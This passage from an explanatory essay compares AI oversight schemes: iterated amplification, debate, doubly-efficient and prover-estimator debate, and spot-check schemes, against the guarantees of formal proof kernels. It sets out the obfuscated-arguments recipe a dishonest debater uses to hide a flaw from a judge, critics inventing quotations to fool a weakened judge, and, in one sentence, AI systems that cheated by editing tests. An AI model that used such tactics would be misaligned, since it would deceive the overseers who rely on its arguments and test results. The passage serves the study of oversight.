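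AI judges can be misled just as easily. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, although the solver and critic both still blustered.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol that accepts an answer based only on checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were one in four and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks about once in 1,000 attempts. Judges who share a blind spot would pass it far more often. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement. For people, combining independent votes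 weighted by confidence was most accurate, at 65.3%.

A proof checker would have rejected the argument about the Chinese ban because the conclusion does not follow from the subclaims. The critic's bluster would not have affected its verdict. Formalization has the same weakness wherever someone has to judge a statement instead of a proof, as when the Fermat agents approved false lemmas.

Many important tasks consist largely of judgements like these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about such a question even when it is separated from a larger one. Splitting a task is useful only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and nobody yet knows how often that is true for this kind of research.

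### Working without an agreed solution

Besides having a proof checker, the Liquid Tensor and Fermat projects had the large advantage of starting from written proofs. Most people and models in the informal experiments had no agreed solution to follow, so crediting the proof checker with the whole difference in results would be unfair.

The film-review experiment is a partial exception, because experts who had read the full review prepared each argument. The judges still accepted invalid steps and disagreed widely, so the lack of a plan was not the only problem. The judges also could not ask for more context or split a difficult step further. The Fermat agents could do both, but they succeeded only after several attempts with less effective coordination had failed.

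The informal experiments had their own advantage, since the researchers could compare the results with correct answers or expert grades. Reppert and colleagues used correct answers to decide which step to improve. A proof kernel can check a proof without an answer key, but a supervisor of a more capable AI system might have nothing to compare the system's work with.

Some older failures may also have become less common. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, while many current models can read a whole novel at once. To separate the effect of the proof checker from that of having a plan, researchers could give two groups the same written proof with errors added, let only one group use a proof assistant, and count the errors each group finds.

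## Theory: when checking the parts is enough to trust the whole

Experiments can show that splitting a task helped a particular judge on particular questions. To find out when a supervisor could rely on splitting in general, theorists write an oversight scheme as a set of rules and try to prove that honest work wins under stated assumptions. The schemes differ mainly in their assumptions about splitting a problem and judging a single step.

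### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a person H should train an AI system X with X's own help. For each question Q,

1. H asks X a series of subquestions,
2. H uses the answers to answer Q, and
3. X learns to predict the answer that H reached.

At first X answers at random, so H can handle only simple questions. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H.

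Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong. X's answer about usefulness could in turn depend on questions about routes, capacity and delays. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as how much risk to accept, and they hope X learns these too.

The key assumption is that a person, H, can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. But nobody checks the subanswers separately, so whether the final answer is right depends on how well H splits questions and combines the subanswers, and on how well X has learned so far.

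Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five kinds of puzzle, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one, each of 64 positions leads to another, and X must find the position reached after a given number of moves. The program splits a 40-move question into two 20-move questions, the second starting where the first ends. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, although its accuracy was slightly lower on questions that needed more layers of splitting. The correct way to split these puzzles was known in advance, so the results don't show whether people can split real tasks.

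The trained system, X, also learns to answer questions directly, without splitting them into parts. Anyone can recheck the pieces of a Lean project, but after amplification a supervisor has only X.

### Debate

In the original version of debate, from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

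Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

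Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Bob can always work out which half contains the lie. It also assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

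They also imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater names the first faulty lemma and the two debaters narrow their disagreement to one small inference. The judge may have to assess that inference without knowing what most of the words mean. They were unsure whether people could do this reliably, but a proof kernel does it routinely.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

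In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A quick test can show that a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes is not prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide all the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which.

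A judge might see through this example, because finding factors is a notoriously hard problem. But Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for less obvious cases. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They assume the subclaim, use it to support their answer, and repeat. After ten independent subclaims of this kind for a wrong answer, the chance that all of them are true is

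(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

The debater can therefore be almost certain that the argument contains a falsehood without knowing where it is.

A judge cannot reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Nearly every step of an obfuscated argument passes a check, as every step of an honest one does. If one of an argument's 10,000 steps is false, checking 100 at random will find it only 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws.

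The trick works because the supervisor cannot check every step and has to guess where the mistake might be. It fails against a proof kernel, which checks every step.

### Writing out the whole argument

Three years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then names one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks it using only the earlier material that step relies on. Bob can find a mistake by doing the same reasoning himself and comparing the results. The honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with an unlimited amount.

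A person makes the same number of judgements however long the argument is. They would read only a few sentences of a legal contract, even though one misplaced comma can cost millions. To answer whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice would have to write a research plan, justify it and carry it out step by step.

The drawback is that somebody has to produce the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could judge may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. They allow for judgements that vary at random, and checked their theorem about this case in Lean. They leave open what happens when people consistently get some questions wrong.

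### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting, but changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. In outline:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
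3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice scores points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points for a larger error. She loses points if she is wrong.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 25 points when the subclaim is true and loses 75 when it is false. Her average score is

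0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0.

Saying that the estimate is too high gives the same average. Alice gains nothing from the obfuscation because she knows no more than Bob does.

The same method can also defeat honest arguments. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 90 subclaims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob could say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He would then reject her conclusion completely while giving each subclaim an 89-in-90 chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only about one percentage point, so Alice would gain almost nothing by challenging any one of them.

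The scheme therefore requires stability. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each correct subanswer has at most a chance ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with a chance of at most ρε. In the example with 90 necessary subclaims, ρ is 90. Now suppose instead that the conclusion is whatever most of 90 studies support, and that 60 of them favour a drug. A critic would have to overturn at least 15 of those 60 to remove the majority. If each has at most a chance ε of being overturned, the average number overturned is at most 60ε, so the chance of overturning 15 or more is at most

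60ε / 15 = 4ε.

Here ρ is only 4, and Bob could reject the conclusion completely only if he were wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable split and can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. They also proved that, for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average score low, even if her split is unstable or obfuscated. Prover–estimator debate therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects correct arguments that have no stable split.

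The protection holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on Bob's computing effort includes a factor of 2³𐞥 for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists but gives no way to find it. Developers would have to hope that training finds one.

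The main theorem originally defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers, now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. Nobody knows how common obfuscated arguments will be in practice, and Irving considers the oversight experiments since 2020 too underpowered to detect them.

### When a few checks are enough

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, present a simpler scheme. Bob first calculates ρ for Alice's split, and she loses if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with higher chances for those that matter more to the conclusion. If Alice falsely claims that 60 of 90 studies favour the drug, at least 15 of the 60 must be lies, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a lie. In general the chance is at least 1/ρ per round, or

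1/ρᵈ

over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking every branch would mean looking at 90⁵, or nearly six billion, final claims. Unlike prover–estimator debate, this scheme works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no scheme can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Their count covers every question Bob or the judge has to settle, including those Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. When a conclusion needs all n of its steps, ρ equals n, so the number of questions must grow with the number of steps. With doubly-efficient debate, a person may need to judge only one of those questions, but Bob still has to settle the rest.

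Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar dividing line using a single AI system. They object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. Their schemes work for conclusions that would still hold if a small share of the system's answers were wrong. If a conclusion would hold with 5% of the answers wrong, it can be false only if more than 5% are wrong, and 60 random checks would then find a wrong answer about 95% of the time. If the conclusion depends on every answer, the supervisor has to check them all.

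| Scheme | Assumption about splitting | Assumption about judging |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person can coordinate copies of the AI system to do better than one copy | The person combines the answers well |
| Debate | The honest side can always find the false part | A person judges the last step correctly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Someone can write out the whole argument in steps a person could check | Judgements are correct, or vary at random without affecting the result much |
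| Prover–estimator debate | A stable split exists, and an honest prover can answer every subclaim | A person judges the last subclaim correctly |
| Li and colleagues' scheme | As above | As above |

A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, so spot checks are least useful for this kind of argument. Formal projects succeed with proofs because checking every step by computer takes little compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims with debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

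### Four conditions that formal projects meet

Formal projects have exact interfaces between pieces, the same quick check for every piece, a rule guaranteeing that accepted pieces combine, and a top-level statement small enough for people to audit. Research advice, policy analysis and code without a specification have only partial substitutes for these.

Anyone who uses a lemma in Lean gets exactly the statement that its author proved. In a transit study, by contrast, one analyst might forecast passenger numbers for a £2 fare while another calculates revenue for a £3 fare. Even if both do their sums correctly, the combined result is meaningless. A shared list of assumptions helps only with the assumptions somebody thought to list. Programming languages can check that a function returns a number, but usually not whether the number is in miles or kilometres. In research advice, a word such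 as "effective" can change meaning between two reports.

Barnes and Christiano met this problem when debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Their solution was to save a copy of the AI debater when it made a statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, which makes it harder for the debater to change its story. But this won't help two honest workers who never notice that they disagree about what a word means.

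Without a kernel, a person usually has to judge each piece, or a model has to imitate that judgement. In the physics debates, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A forecast about a transit system may take ten years to test. Programmers can easily run automated tests on every change, but tests cover only the chosen inputs, and AI systems have sometimes cheated by editing the tests. A checker that has been proved correct, like the one for CompCert's register allocation, would be better, but somebody first has to state what makes an output acceptable.

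Combining correct pieces can also produce a wrong answer. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that calculates results for hundreds of subgroups in a social science study and reports the most surprising one. With 100 subgroups, no real effects and the usual 5% threshold, about five results will look significant by chance. A reviewer who checked each calculation would find nothing wrong. In the scheme Li and colleagues propose, everyone agrees in advance on how to combine the pieces, for example by accepting a claim if most published papers support it. But if journals rarely publish negative results, this rule can give the wrong answer even when the debaters describe every paper correctly.

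For policy, the combining step includes value judgements that no rule can settle. Developers test code by running the parts together, which reveals only the problems those runs trigger. Barnes and Christiano let debaters argue about whether the subclaims support the answer, so the combining step at least gets some scrutiny.

When the fourth condition holds, people can ignore most of a formal project. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which readers can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. A recommendation to build one transit system rather than another is even shorter, but people can't tell what they would be accepting unless they also read the supporting analysis, which covers the costs, the risks and who would lose their bus service.

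A request for a new software feature can be just as short and leave out most of what the customer expects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a debate about a code change. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result, and the programmer cites the documentation of a library it uses. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of that library. A person could check this quickly, but probably would not have thought to list it as a requirement. Of the three kinds of work, code comes closest to meeting the conditions, because people can at least run it and observe the result.

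### One undetected error in ten thousand

If a project has n pieces and each independently has a chance p of containing an undetected fatal error, the chance that the whole is sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

The Fermat formalization has 29,511 theorems. If each has an independent probability p of being unsound, the whole would be sound about 5% of the time when p is 1 in 10,000, and about 97% of the time when p is 1 in a million.

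Reviewers could produce both of these figures. Suppose 1 piece in 100 is fatally wrong and a reviewer misses 1 in 100 of the wrong pieces. Each piece then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an undetected error. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes are independent reduces that chance to 1 in a million. But if the second reviewer misses 1 in 10 of the errors the first one missed, as might happen if both are copies of one model, the whole is sound only about 74% of the time.

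The calculation does not apply to a shared proof kernel, because its mistakes are not independent from piece to piece. If the kernel is sound, every piece it accepts is correctly proved, whether there are ten or 29,511, but a fault in it puts all of them in doubt. If there is a 1% chance of such a fault, a larger project has more opportunities to run into it, but the risk to the whole never rises above 1%.

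The kernel is therefore a single point of failure. A second kernel protects well against accidents but less well against a deliberate attack, because one proof can exploit unrelated faults in both kernels, as Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did. To expose faults earlier, the Lean Kernel Arena tests many checkers on proofs they should accept and proofs they should reject.

Concentrating the risk in one small program lets developers spend years testing it, and each fix benefits every project that uses it. Nobody could give that much attention to each of 29,511 separate reviews.

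### Whether the specification is the hard part

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters for most work, because a kernel is useful only after somebody has stated exactly what they want. Fermat's Last Theorem had a precise statement, but nobody can write down what makes a transit system good. If stating the goal is most of the difficulty, splitting and checking the rest solves the easier part of the problem. Even experts leave things out of software specifications. IronFleet's, for example, allowed a server to carry out the same request twice.

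One answer, from Christiano and colleagues, is that people need not state the goal in advance. In amplification, the goal is implicit in how a person splits questions and combines the answers. Someone comparing two transit designs may be able to say that a particular delay matters more than a particular saving, without having a formula for every such choice. But this approach depends on people making good judgements each time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* similarly lists good human input among the things debate would need.

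People can also specify part of what they want. The requirement that a program never crash leaves out nearly everything about its purpose, yet it was worth proving for 123 libraries. A supervisor could have a computer check such properties and save human attention for the rest. The risk is that people start to treat the part they could specify as the whole.
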